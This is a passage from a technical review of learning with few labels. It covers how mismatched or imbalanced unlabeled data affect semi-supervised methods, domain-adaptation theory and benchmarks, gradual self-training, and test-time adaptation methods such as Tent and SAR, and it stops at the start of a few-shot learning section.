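Jia, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms in Open Environments*, measured accuracy as a function of the degree of mismatch, $t$, which runs from 0 (the unlabeled data match the labeled data) to 1. They trained each method at six values of $t$, three times each, and drew a curve $\text{Acc}(t)$ through the averages. Two numbers summarize how far a method strays from its accuracy on matched data:

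$$\sigma_E = \Big|\text{Acc}(0) - \int_0^1 \text{Acc}(t)\,dt\Big| \qquad \sigma_W = \Big|\text{Acc}(0) - \min_t \text{Acc}(t)\Big|$$

$\sigma_E$ compares matched data with the average over all degrees of mismatch, and $\sigma_W$ compares it with the worst case. Smaller values count as more robust. A method that ignored its unlabeled data would score zero on both, so these scores mean little without the method's accuracy.

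In the first kind of mismatch, the unlabeled data have the same classes and features as the labeled data but a different distribution. One test used a table of measurements of printed letters, with five labeled examples per letter. The labeled and test examples came from the half of each class nearest its center, and the unlabeled examples came from progressively farther out. Supervised training on the labels alone gave 66.0% accuracy. FixMatch beat that on matched data, with 73.9%, but fell to 58.8% at worst. FreeMatch was below supervised training even on matched data, with 62.9%, and dropped to 40.6%. Virtual adversarial training fell from 72.5% to 68.6%, staying above supervised training throughout.

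Three other methods, including Mean Teacher, each had the same accuracy to three decimal places at every degree of mismatch. Since the unlabeled examples changed completely, this suggests they had almost no influence on training.

The second kind is a mismatch in features, where the unlabeled examples lack some of the information in the labeled ones. Jia and colleagues converted unlabeled CIFAR-10 photographs to grayscale and kept the labeled ones in color. SoftMatch's accuracy fell from 66.1% to 45.3%, below the 47.3% for supervised training. The drop was smaller on news articles. When some of the unlabeled articles were missing half their words, FixMatch's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 85.8% at worst, still above the supervised model's 84.4%.

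Unlabeled data can also make a model worse when it includes classes missing from the labeled data. When five CIFAR-10 classes were labeled and the other five appeared only among the unlabeled images, FixMatch's accuracy fell from 70.5% to 47.9% and FlexMatch's from 80.6% to 61.4%, both below the 64.3% from supervised training.

Averaged over all methods and datasets, the worst-case gap $\sigma_W$ was 2.8 percentage points for mismatched distributions, 3.9 for mismatched features and 4.4 for mismatched classes. Jia and colleagues conclude that feature and class mismatches deserve more attention. The ranking is only rough, though, because a feature mismatch, such as a gray photograph, and an unfamiliar class can't be measured on a common scale.

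Some mismatched data helped. In one test, the model had labels for 100 IMDB film reviews, and some or all of the unlabeled reviews came from Amazon. Supervised training scored 57.1%. Pseudo-labeling scored 54.5% when all the unlabeled reviews were from IMDB and 63.4% on average across the degrees of mismatch. People praise and criticize films and products in similar words, so a model could plausibly learn something about IMDB reviews from Amazon reviews. The evidence is thin, however, because random guessing scores 50% on this task and pseudo-labeling's accuracy changed by 8 points on average from one degree of mismatch to the next.

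The theory in the same paper shows why a little mismatch can do a lot of damage when labels are scarce. Jia and colleagues prove an upper bound on the error of a model trained on $n_l$ labeled examples and on unlabeled examples with weights $w_i$. The bound depends on the mismatched examples' share of the total weight:

$$\frac{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{mismatched}} w_i}{n_l + \sum_i w_i}$$

This share enters the upper bound twice, because mismatched examples both produce wrong pseudo-labels and pull the final model toward the wrong population. With 100 labeled examples and 900 unlabeled ones, 300 of which belong to unseen classes, the share is 300/1,000, or 30%, if all weights are 1. If a method could recognize those 300 examples and cut their weight to 0.1, the share would be 30/730, or about 4%. The bound limits how large the error can be but doesn't predict the actual error, so it is compatible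 with the Amazon result.

### Adding unseen classes without removing useful images

Most of these experiments kept the size of the unlabeled set fixed, so adding images from unseen classes meant removing useful ones. If 60% of 25,000 unlabeled images come from unseen classes, only 10,000 useful ones remain. Either change could lower accuracy. He, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model*, argue that this flaw undermines the earlier evidence that unseen classes do harm.

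In their own experiments, they kept the useful images constant and only added others. On CIFAR-10, the first five classes (airplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer) had 100 labels in total, and the number of unlabeled images from the other five classes rose from none to 25,000. A similar test on CIFAR-100 used 1,000 labels for 50 classes. The table gives test accuracy in percent on the labeled classes, averaged over three runs. ICT is a form of consistency training that uses blended images, and the last three methods are designed to handle unseen classes.

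| Method | CIFAR-10, no unseen classes | CIFAR-10, 25,000 unseen-class images | CIFAR-100, no unseen classes | CIFAR-100, 25,000 unseen-class images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 61.7 | 61.7 | 42.2 | 42.2 |
| FixMatch | 61.2 | 36.5 | 44.1 | 17.6 |
| FreeMatch | 76.0 | 44.0 | 45.5 | 35.4 |
| FlexMatch | 77.0 | 63.8 | 44.3 | 31.7 |
| SoftMatch | 76.4 | 60.7 | 45.5 | 40.8 |
| Virtual adversarial training | 71.0 | 63.9 | 44.6 | 40.3 |
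| Pseudo-labeling | 67.7 | 65.4 | 42.1 | 41.3 |
| ICT | 61.8 | 62.1 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| UASD | 61.8 | 61.8 | 41.5 | 41.1 |
| OpenMatch | 71.3 | 47.3 | 36.7 | 29.2 |
| Fix-A-Step | 66.2 | 50.9 | 44.8 | 24.1 |

The harm persists after the correction. Of the 15 methods tested on CIFAR-10, 13 lost accuracy as unseen classes entered the unlabeled data. Only six of those 13 ended below the supervised model, because the others had started far enough ahead of it. On CIFAR-100 the initial leads were small, and all 14 methods tested ended below the supervised model, some by a fraction of a point.

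FixMatch's figures need some caution because this version was evidently not working well even before unseen classes were added. With 20 labels per class and no unseen classes, it did slightly worse than supervised training on the labels alone. Sohn and colleagues had reached about 95% on all ten classes with 25 labels per class, and even Jia and colleagues, using the same software toolkit, got 70.5% on five classes. FreeMatch gives clearer evidence, since it went from 14 points above supervised training to 18 points below as unseen classes were added.

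He and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, holding the unseen-class images constant and removing useful ones. FlexMatch scored 75.6% with all the useful images, 71.8% with a fifth of them and 62.6% with none. Their objection to the earlier tests is therefore correct, but most of the drop came from removing the last fifth of the useful images. They acknowledge that the older design has a practical advantage, because a team usually collects a fixed amount of unlabeled data without knowing how much of it belongs to the labeled classes.

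In their abstract, they nonetheless put the conclusion mildly, writing that unseen classes "do not necessarily impair" these models and may even improve them. Some results fit this. FixMatch rose from 61.2% to 71.0% when they added 5,000 images of trucks, and to about 70% with 5,000 handwritten digits. But adding 5,000 images of frogs lowered it to 50.4%, and adding the digits lowered FlexMatch from 77.0% to about 61% and virtual adversarial training from 71.0% to about 57%. FixMatch's gains were also measured from a suspiciously low starting score.

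The gains on news articles have a similar weakness. FlexMatch's accuracy rose from 73.4% to 86.7% as unseen topics were added, but it swung between 80% and 96% in between. In a similar test on the same collection, Jia and colleagues measured 97.3% before adding any unseen topics. Unstable training seems a more likely explanation for the gains than any benefit from the unseen topics.

Unseen classes had little effect on a dataset of 100 ImageNet classes, where FixMatch's accuracy fell from 28.2% to 25.4%. No method exceeded 30% on that dataset, so there wasn't much accuracy to lose. Across all these tests, unseen classes didn't always do harm, but a team with a few labels per class should expect them to.

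How close the unseen classes are to the labeled ones also matters. Most methods did worse with digits than with other CIFAR-10 classes, even though dogs might seem more likely than digits to confuse a cat classifier. He and colleagues suggest that images closer to the labeled classes do less damage because they still carry useful information, much as blends of labeled images do. Most methods also did better when the unseen images came from more classes. With 5,000 unseen-class images, FlexMatch scored 65.8% when they all came from one class and 71.5% when they came from five.

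### Methods that try to filter the data

Researchers call a semi-supervised method "safe" if it is designed to limit the damage from unsuitable unlabeled data. One such method, UASD, averages the network's past predictions for each unlabeled image. It leaves the image out if the average is not confident enough, and otherwise trains the network toward the averaged probabilities. An image that the network first classifies as a cat and later as a deer will therefore tend to be left out, even if each prediction was confident.

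OpenMatch extends FixMatch with a separate yes-or-no classifier for each class. Given a scan of a bladder tumor, it would pick the likelier of the radiologists' two labels, say prostate cancer, and then use the prostate cancer classifier to check whether the scan fits that label. If the output is no, OpenMatch treats the scan as an outlier. OpenMatch also trains these classifiers to give consistent outputs for altered versions of the same image.

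Fix-A-Step treats any unlabeled image as potentially useful, so it doesn't try to identify outliers. At each training step, it computes one weight update that would reduce the loss on the labeled images and another that would reduce the loss on the unlabeled ones. If the two conflict, it discards the unlabeled update. Suppose a network has two weights and the labeled update is (1, 0). An unlabeled update of (0.5, 1) is compatible because both updates raise the first weight. An unlabeled update of (−0.5, 1) would partly undo the labeled one, so Fix-A-Step would drop it.

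None of these methods did well at both gaining from good data and withstanding bad data. In the CIFAR-10 test by He and colleagues, OpenMatch and Fix-A-Step held up better than FixMatch but ended 14 and 11 points below supervised training. Jia and colleagues found an average worst-case gap of 19.7 points for Fix-A-Step, the largest of all the methods they tested, compared with 16.4 for FixMatch. Another safe method, MTCF, alternates between training the network and updating an outlier score for each image. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 77.2% to 69.2% but stayed well above that of supervised training. On CIFAR-100, it scored at most 25%, compared with 42% for supervised training.

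UASD's accuracy barely changed in any of these tests. On CIFAR-10 it was 61.8% both with and without unseen classes, but supervised training on the labeled images alone gave 61.7%. ICT was almost as steady and gained almost as little. He et al. attribute ICT's steadiness to its blending of images, but the explanation may simply be that neither method learned much from the unlabeled data.

These filters are also limited because they learn from the same few labels as the classifier. If a network trained on 20 labeled images of deer classifies a horse as a deer with high confidence, a filter based on that confidence will keep the horse image. Fix-A-Step has a related problem, because an update can be consistent with all 100 labels and still be wrong about the class as a whole.

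### Screening the data before training

Another option is to clean the unlabeled set once, before the semi-supervised method sees it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *USE*, first train a model on the labeled examples alone and compute the entropy of its prediction for each unlabeled example:

$$h = -\big(p_1 \ln p_1 + p_2 \ln p_2 + \dots + p_k \ln p_k\big)$$

where $p_1, \dots, p_k$ are the probabilities that the model gives the $k$ classes. Entropy is 0 if one class gets a probability of 100%, and $\ln k$ if all classes get the same probability. For the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the maximum is about 4.6.

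The method then plots how common each entropy value is and compares the curve with a flat line, which represents evenly spread entropies. Suitable images mostly have low entropy, so the curve starts above the line. The cutoff is the point where the curve first drops below the line, and the method discards every image with a higher entropy. This removes the need to choose a threshold by hand, which is useful when there are few labels for testing one.

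Chen and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 with two labels per class. They started with 50,000 suitable unlabeled images and, like He and colleagues, kept them all while adding unsuitable ones, until those made up 80% of the set. Screening greatly helped methods without a confidence threshold. With everyday photographs from Tiny ImageNet added, virtual adversarial training fell from 69.8% to 55.8% without screening, and from 73.2% to 70.4% with it. With house numbers from SVHN added, MixMatch fell from 63.4% to 49.1% without screening, and from 66.2% to 65.4% with it.

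Screening improved virtual adversarial training by more than three points even when there were no unsuitable images to remove. Part of the benefit must therefore come from dropping CIFAR-100 images that were hard for the first model.

FixMatch held up fairly well without screening. Its accuracy rose from 67.5% to 69.6% as house numbers were added to the unlabeled data, and screening lowered its average from 67.8% to 66.9%. With Tiny ImageNet photographs it ended at 64.0%, just under the supervised model's 64.7%. That gap is far smaller than the 25-point loss that He and colleagues measured, but the starting points were very different. A supervised accuracy of 65% from two labels per class suggests that the network had been pretrained, and a network that already has good general features is less likely to be confidently wrong about a house number. FixMatch's own confidence threshold would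 then exclude most of the house numbers.

The quality of the first model limits how well screening works. With 1,000 labels instead of 200, screening raised the average accuracy of every method tested, including FixMatch's, from 82.7% to 84.5% with Tiny ImageNet photographs. On Yelp reviews, it changed average accuracy by less than one point. Tiny ImageNet photographs were also harder to detect than house numbers because their entropies were spread almost evenly from low to high, so many passed the screening.

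### When the classes are right but their proportions are unknown

Filtering can't solve every problem, because unlabeled data can make a model worse even when every example belongs to one of the right classes. The radiologists may have labeled 50 scans with cancer and 50 without, while only a few percent of routine scans show cancer. Many methods perform worse on such imbalanced data, partly because they implicitly rely on classes being about equally common.

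*Beyond Distribution Estimation* (Hou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how class imbalance in the unlabeled data affects semi-supervised methods, using CIFAR-10 with four labels per class and 11,650 unlabeled images. One unlabeled set had equal numbers of images from all ten classes. A "long-tailed" set had 150 times as many images in the largest class as in the smallest, and a third set had the same imbalance in an arbitrary order. FreeMatch scored 69.9% on the even set, 46.9% on the long-tailed set and 45.4% on the arbitrary set. FixMatch fell less, from 58.8% to 45.3% and 48.4% respectively. Results varied a lot between the three runs of each test, with a standard deviation of ten points for FreeMatch on the even set.

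FreeMatch's larger fall is consistent with its design, since part of its loss encourages varied predictions. The largest class made up 43% of the imbalanced set. If a method spread its pseudo-labels evenly across classes, only 10% of the images could get that class's label, so at least about a third of all pseudo-labels would have to be wrong. FreeMatch's loss pushes predictions in the same direction, but less strongly.

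Several methods estimate how common each class is and correct for it, but 40 labels give them little information. One of them, SimPro, scored about 16% on every version of the test, even when the classes were equally common. A more recent method, CPG, reached 50.2% on the arbitrary mix, only slightly more than FixMatch.

Hou and colleagues therefore designed a method, SAGE, that doesn't estimate the proportions. It describes each unlabeled image by its position relative to a set of fixed, evenly spaced directions in the network's feature space. SAGE links images with similar descriptions and follows these links for five steps, so two images can count as related through others between them. The network then learns to give related images similar features. Because the directions are fixed before training, a very common class can't shift them toward its own features.

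SAGE also keeps pseudo-labels away from the final classifier. The network has two classification layers on top of its shared features. The first, which serves as the final classifier, trains only on real labels. Its predictions supply pseudo-labels for the second, which the method discards after training. The pseudo-labels can still improve the shared features, but they cannot directly shift the final classifier's boundaries. Adding the second layer to a simple baseline raised average accuracy over eight tests from 45.6% to 49.6%. Giving less weight to doubtful pseudo-labels raised it to 55.0%, and adding the links between images raised it to 57.9%.

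On the arbitrary mix, SAGE scored 61.2%, 11 points more than CPG but well below its own 77.0% on the even set. In a separate test with a milder imbalance, Hou and colleagues also added images from ten unseen classes. SAGE reached 60.9%, compared with 56.1% for the best of three methods designed for unseen classes. These results show how much accuracy depends on the class mix. However, Hou and colleagues did not report the score of a network trained on only the 40 labels, so we can't tell whether discarding the unlabeled images would have been better.

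## Does unlabeled data from a new domain help a model work there?

Now suppose the radiologists want to use their detector at a new hospital, with different patients and a different scanner. Their 100 labeled scans come from the earlier study, but the new hospital has sent them thousands of unlabeled scans. Researchers call the study the source domain and the new hospital the target domain. Domain adaptation is the problem of making a model trained in the source domain work in the target domain.

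### What the error in a new domain depends on

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper bound on the error in the target domain. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it holds for every rule $h$ in a chosen family:

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda$$

Here $\varepsilon_S(h)$ and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ are the rule's error rates in the source and the target. The distance term $\tfrac{1}{2}d(S,T)$ is the largest difference, over all pairs of rules in the family, between how often the two rules disagree in one domain and how often they disagree in the other. The last term, $\lambda$, is the sum of the source and target errors of the best joint rule $h^*$, the rule for which that sum is smallest.

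The proof compares $h$ with $h^*$. In the target, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. The rate at which they disagree differs between the domains by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d$, and in the source they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound. If the detector has a 5% error on study scans, $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ is 10% and $\lambda$ is 4%, then its error at the new hospital is at most 19%.

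The team can estimate the first term from its labeled scans. To estimate the second, the distance term, it trains a classifier on unlabeled scans to tell the two domains apart. The term is 1 minus the sum of the best such classifier's error rates in the two domains. If that classifier gets 45% of each domain's scans wrong, the term is 10%. If it makes no mistakes, the term is 100% and the bound is useless. This is a real risk because the hospital was easy to predict from the features of all 20 pathology models described earlier.

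The team can't estimate $\lambda$ without target labels. Suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly from 0 to 1 in the source data and at two new hospitals. The label is positive above 0.5 in the source data and at the first hospital, but positive below 0.5 at the second. The unlabeled data look identical at both hospitals, and their distance from the source is zero, but the source rule is always right at the first and always wrong at the second. Only $\lambda$ differs, at 0 for the first hospital and 100% for the second. Real hospitals are unlikely to have opposite labels, but they may use different diagnostic criteria, which also raises $\lambda$.

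### Reweighting examples and matching features

Importance weighting makes the labeled examples resemble the target population. It multiplies each one's loss by

$$w(x) = \frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}$$

which is how common such an input is in the target divided by how common it is in the source. The correction for label shift described earlier does the same with classes. Suppose 20% of the study's patients are over 70, compared with 60% at the new hospital. Scans of older patients then get a weight of 3, and scans of younger patients a weight of 0.5.

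The weights make the result noisier. By the usual formula, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, the 100 weighted scans are only as informative as 50 equally weighted ones. If ten independent features each shifted as much as age does, the 100 would be halved ten times, to about a tenth of a scan. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, note that the density ratio often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The method also needs the domains to overlap, because no weight helps if the new scanner produces images unlike any in the study, and it assumes that a given input has the same label probabilities in both domains.

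That last assumption is hard to check because identifying the type of shift from unlabeled data is generally difficult or impossible, according to Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026) in *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift*. Their method doesn't assume a type of shift, but it needs weak supervision from the new domain, such as two sets of examples with different, known class proportions.

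Another approach is to learn features that have similar distributions in both domains. A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) trains a second classifier to predict the domain from the features, and penalizes features that make this easy. CORAL, short for correlation alignment, penalizes differences between the means and covariances of the features in the two domains.

Both methods are designed to shrink the distance term, but they can also raise $\lambda$. Suppose half of the study's scans show cancer, compared with 10% of the new hospital's. A feature that detects cancer perfectly will then have different distributions in the two domains, so forcing those distributions to be identical makes the feature less accurate. Any classifier built on perfectly matched features flags the same share of scans in both places. If it is perfect on the study, it flags 50% of the new hospital's scans,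 so at least 40% of all scans there are false alarms. Even with equal proportions, the method might match the new hospital's healthy scans to the study's cancer scans. Kumagai and colleagues note that invariant features often bring no improvement because training never directly minimizes the target error.

### Self-training when the change is gradual

Self-training across domains starts with a model trained on labeled source data, which then pseudo-labels the target data. If too many of these pseudo-labels are wrong, training on them reinforces the model's errors, a problem called confirmation bias. Success therefore depends heavily on the size of the shift between domains. A large shift is easier to handle if it happens in small steps and unlabeled data are available from each step.

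Suppose each input is a single number. Class A is spread evenly from −3 to −1 and class B from 1 to 3, so a model puts its boundary at 0. Both classes then shift right by 0.5 a year. After a year, A runs from −2.5 to −0.5 and B from 1.5 to 3.5. The old boundary still labels every point correctly, and retraining the model on the labels it assigned moves the boundary to 0.5, the middle of the new gap. If this is repeated every year, the model still labels every point correctly after eight years, with its boundary at 4, between A (now 1 to 3) and B (now 5 to 7).

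A model that skips the years in between fails because its boundary is still at 0 and class A now lies exactly where B used to be. It gives every point the pseudo-label B, so half of the labels are wrong and no training point is labeled A.

Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern in real photographs. They trained a network to classify American high school seniors by gender, using 2,000 labeled portraits from 1905 to 1935. It was 98% accurate on other portraits from those years and 75% on portraits from 1969 to 1973. They compared three ways of using unlabeled portraits, and repeated the comparison on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, rotated by up to 60 degrees.

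| Training | Portraits | Rotated digits |
|---|---|---|
| Source labels only | 75.3% | 31.9% |
| Self-training on the target | 76.9% | 33.0% |
| Self-training on all unlabeled images at once | 78.9% | 38.0% |
| Self-training in order, step by step | 83.8% | 87.9% |

The method in the third row also used images from the intermediate stages, so most of the benefit came from their order. The steps also have to be small for each individual image. In another test, Kumar and colleagues kept the same end points but made the transition by mixing in a growing share of fully rotated digits, and accuracy was 33.5%, about the same as with one jump. Replacing a hospital's scanners one by one resembles this mixing, whereas the slow aging of a scanner resembles gradual rotation.

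Their theory limits how much the loss can grow at each step, provided that the points move less than the margin, which is the distance between the model's boundary and the data. If the points move by a fraction $r$ of the margin, a step can multiply the loss by at most $2/(1-r)$, plus terms for sampling error and for the best possible rule. In the example above, the margin is 1 and $r$ is 0.5, so the factor is 4. A model that starts with a loss of 1% could then reach 4% after one step, 16% after two and 64% after three. Kumar and colleagues show that the loss can actually grow exponentially in the worst case. But if each class is a round bell curve, the starting classifier is good and the data is unlimited, self-training finds the best boundary at every step, so this growth doesn't occur.

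Accuracy depended on regularization, which limits how freely the model can fit its data, and on using definite labels instead of probabilities. Without regularization, the model that produced the pseudo-labels already fits them, so training need not change it. A model that trains on its own probabilities is likewise already at the optimum. On rotated digits, accuracy fell from 84% to 46% without regularization and to 44% with probabilities as labels.

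### Spurious features can fade or grow

The new hospital's scans might also help the detector stop relying on a spurious feature. Suppose the bright border is correlated with cancer in the labeled scans but unrelated to it at the new hospital. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) prove in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* that self-training can then make the detector stop using the border, even though nothing in the method specifies which feature is spurious.

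They study a linear classifier whose score $s$ is the sum of a part from the real signal and a part from the spurious feature. The sign of $s$ gives the class, and its size gives the confidence. Self-training lowers a loss close to $e^{-|s|}$, which is smaller when the classifier is more confident in either class. Suppose the signal contributes 2 to a scan's score, and the border adds or subtracts 1 at random. The average loss is $(e^{-3}+e^{-1})/2 \approx 0.21$. Without the border it would be $e^{-2} \approx 0.14$, so training reduces the border's weight. But if the signal contributes 0, the loss is $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$ with the border and 1 without it, so training increases the border's weight.

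The outcome depends on which kind of scan has more influence. In their proof, Chen and colleagues assume that the classes are well separated, that the source classifier is fairly accurate on the target, and that it doesn't rely too heavily on the spurious feature. Even when average confidence is high, a few uncertain examples can push the model toward the spurious feature, because examples it already classifies with extreme confidence barely affect training. Chen and colleagues exclude this case by assuming a smooth range of confidence between the two extremes.

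In one experiment, hair color matched gender perfectly in the labeled source photographs of celebrities and was unrelated to it in the unlabeled target photographs. Self-training raised target accuracy from 81% to 88%, and most of the corrected predictions were for blond women, men with other hair colors, and people with hats or unusual hairstyles. In another experiment, each digit's color agreed with its class 95% of the time in the source data and was random in the target data. Self-training raised target accuracy from 82% to 91%. But when Chen and colleagues increased the agreement to 97%, the source model started at 72% and self-training lowered its accuracy to 67%. Without target labels, a team couldn't tell whether self-training had helped or hurt.

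### Eight real shifts

The experiments described so far used shifts that suited the theory. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) tested a wider range. WILDS is a collection of datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as new hospitals or new countries. The team added 14.5 million unlabeled examples to eight of these datasets and ran more than 600 experiments. The unlabeled data came from the target domain where possible, but from other domains for the datasets of animal camera photos and online comments. The team tuned each method on labeled data from a separate validation domain.

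The table gives average scores on the target data. Each task has its own scale, and higher is better. Noisy Student is a form of self-training that finishes training one model before using its pseudo-labels to train the next. The last column is for networks that were first trained on the unlabeled data with an artificial task, such as filling in missing words.

| Task and shift | Labels alone | CORAL | DANN | Pseudo-labeling | FixMatch | Noisy Student | Pretraining on unlabeled data |
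|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumors in tissue, new hospital | 82.0 | 77.9 | 68.4 | 67.7 | 71.0 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| Land use from space, later years | 34.8 | 34.1 | 34.6 | 33.7 | 32.1 | 37.8 | 36.3 |
| Animal species, new cameras | 32.2 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 30.3 | 31.0 | 32.1 | 29.0 |
| Wealth from space, new countries | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.33 | – | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Heads of wheat, new fields | 50.5 | – | – | 42.7 | – | 49.3 | – |
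| Activity of molecules, new structures | 28.3 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 19.7 | – | 27.5 | – |
| Toxic comments, worst-served group | 66.6 | – | – | 66.9 | – | – | 65.7 |
| Star ratings, new reviewers | 54.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 52.3 | – | – | 53.9 |

Only 5 of the 35 combinations beat training on labels alone, and one of those did so by 0.3 points, well within the noise. The other four are Noisy Student and pretraining, each on the tissue and land-use images. Even for tissue, the simpler step of randomly altering the labeled images, including their colors, helped more than Noisy Student. It raised accuracy from 70.8% to 82.0% without any unlabeled data, probably because hospitals stain tissue in slightly different colors.

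Faulty code is unlikely to explain the poor results, because all the methods except CORAL beat training on labeled data alone on a standard test that moves from photographs to sketches. FixMatch did very well on that test. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that it does poorly on WILDS because it updates its pseudo-labels constantly from the start, while Noisy Student generates them only after a model has finished training. The unlabeled images also contained plenty of useful information, since training with their true labels raised the land-use score to 58.7 and the animal score to 44.0.

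Most WILDS datasets have many thousands of labels, so these results show the effect of a change of domain without a shortage of labels. A team with 100 labels would start with a worse model, which would have more room to improve but would also produce more wrong pseudo-labels.

### Adapting while the model is in use

All of these methods need the unlabeled data before training ends. Test-time adaptation instead updates a trained model on the inputs it receives in use, without labels or the original training data. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) introduced the best-known version, *Tent*, which lowers the entropy of the model's predictions. The rationale, according to *WISE-ATTA* (2026), is that many shifts mainly make a model less confident without changing the class it predicts.

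Tent changes less than 1% of the network's weights. Many image networks contain batch-normalization layers, which transform each feature $x$ into

$$x' = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Normally, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation in the training data. Tent computes them from the current batch of test images instead. If a new scanner makes every image darker, subtracting the new mean removes much of the difference. Tent then adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in one small step to lower the batch's average entropy, and uses the adjusted network for the next batch.

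On the most heavily damaged CIFAR-10 images, updating only the normalization means and standard deviations cut the error from 40.8% to 17.3%, and Tent cut it to 14.3%, so most of the gain came from the normalization. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) found the same pattern across 75 combinations of damage type and severity, where Tent gained 13.3 points on average and normalization alone gained 12.2. Each method made the model worse in 6 or 7 of the combinations, mostly mild ones where the original model was already at least 90% accurate.

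Tent also needs a model that is already fairly accurate in the new domain, as expected from the theory of spurious features. When Wang and colleagues applied it to a model moved from house numbers to handwritten digits, one pass through the data reduced the error from 18.2% to 10.0%. When they moved a model from handwritten digits to house numbers, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

### Collapse, and attempts to prevent it

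A model can reduce its entropy to zero by confidently predicting the same class for every image. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* how easily Tent starts doing this. They used the most heavily damaged ImageNet images and varied how the images arrived: sorted by class, one at a time, or with 15 kinds of damage mixed in one long stream. The table gives accuracy in percent, including for SAR, their own method.

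| Network | Method | Sorted by class | One at a time | Mixed damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalization | No adaptation | 18.0 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
| | Tent | 2.1 | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| ResNet-50, group normalization | No adaptation | 30.6 | 30.6 | 30.6 |
| | Tent | 22.0 | 21.5 | 13.4 |
| | SAR | 37.2 | 34.5 | 38.3 |
| Vision transformer, layer normalization | No adaptation | 29.9 | 29.9 | 29.9 |
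| | Tent | 47.3 | 47.7 | 16.5 |
| | SAR | 58.0 | 56.3 | 57.1 |

With 1,000 classes, random guessing is 0.1% accurate. Batch normalization causes much of the problem because it subtracts the batch's mean. The mean of a single image describes that image rather than the new domain, and if every image in a batch shows a frog, subtracting the mean removes some of the features that identify frogs. Group and layer normalization avoid this by computing their statistics within each image, but networks that use them can still collapse. How abruptly this happens isn't visible in the averages. On images sorted by class, Tent raised the transformer's accuracy from 29.1% to 54.4% for one kind of blur but lowered it from 6.7% to 1.4% for one kind of noise.

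SAR adds three safeguards. It skips images whose entropy is above a fixed limit, because some of them cause large, erratic updates. It looks for weights where small changes barely affect the entropy, so that a bad update does less damage. And it restores the original weights when average entropy becomes suspiciously low. On snowy images sorted by class, the transformer scored 10% with plain entropy minimization, 13% with the first safeguard, 20% with the first two and 49% with all three, so the reset gave the largest gain.

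Other methods reset the model on a schedule, typically every 1,000 steps. *RDumb++* (2026) points out that a scheduled reset can discard useful adaptation or come only after the model has collapsed. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports large drops in accuracy right after each reset, which would be a serious problem in a hospital. Guha Majumdar and Saha, however, saw no collapse over 256 batches of damaged CIFAR-10 images, an easier task with ten classes.

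Filtering can also discard too much data. In the same study, a method called EATA, which skips uncertain and repetitive images, differed from plain normalization by only 0.09 points on average. This is probably because the study set EATA to skip any image whose prediction had a similarity above 0.05 to the running average of earlier predictions. With ten equally common classes, even a fully confident prediction has a similarity of about 0.32 to that average, so the filter would have discarded almost every image.

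*Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) traces collapse to an earlier stage, when the domain shift makes clusters of different classes merge in the network's features. Entropy minimization then compresses the merged cluster as if it were a single class. The paper's remedy balances how much each predicted class contributes to the updates, and it prevented collapse on medical and ordinary images. But it may work less well when some classes are much rarer than others, as cancer is in routine scans.

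Several methods from 2026 work on one image at a time. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) compares each image's features with a fixed ideal point for each class, taken from the original model. In *Continual Test-Time Adaptation via Entropy Sensitivity-Guidance in Strict Online Setting*, Doloriel, Zhang and colleagues (2026) blank out parts of an image and use the resulting changes in entropy to decide whether to learn from it. They report steady gains without resetting the model, though on artificially damaged images.

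Recent results on natural shifts are as mixed as those on WILDS. *Test-Time Adaptation for EEG Foundation Models* (2026) tested models trained on brain recordings and found that adaptation often made them worse. Methods that update weights by gradient steps were more prone to this than T3A, which leaves the network unchanged and adjusts only a typical example of each class. *Evaluating Test-Time Adaptation For Facial Expression Recognition Under Natural Cross-Dataset Distribution Shifts* (Turnbull, Grover and colleagues, 2026) found gains of up to 11.34%. Tent and SAR did best when the new photographs were clean, and T3A did best when the datasets differed more, so a team would have to know what kind of shift it faces to choose among them.

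A few labels from the new domain can help with that choice. *WISE-ATTA* studies when to request one for a model in use, given a limited budget. Ben-David and colleagues analyze training on a mixture that gives weight $\alpha$ to the error on target labels and $1-\alpha$ to the error on source labels. The mixture's true error differs from the target error by at most $(1-\alpha)\big(\tfrac{1}{2}d+\lambda\big)$. With the figures from the start of this section, this limit is 14 percentage points for source labels alone and 7 for an equal mixture. At $\alpha = 1$ the difference disappears, but the model is then trained only on the few labeled scans from the new hospital.

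## How do few-shot methods learn new classes, and what happens when the domain changes?

Domain adaptation assumes that the new hospital's scans show the same classes as the old ones. But the radiologists may also need to recognize a new class, such as a rare tumor for which they have only five confirmed scans. Few-shot methods differ in what they learn from the base classes and in how they use the five scans.

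### Training in episodes

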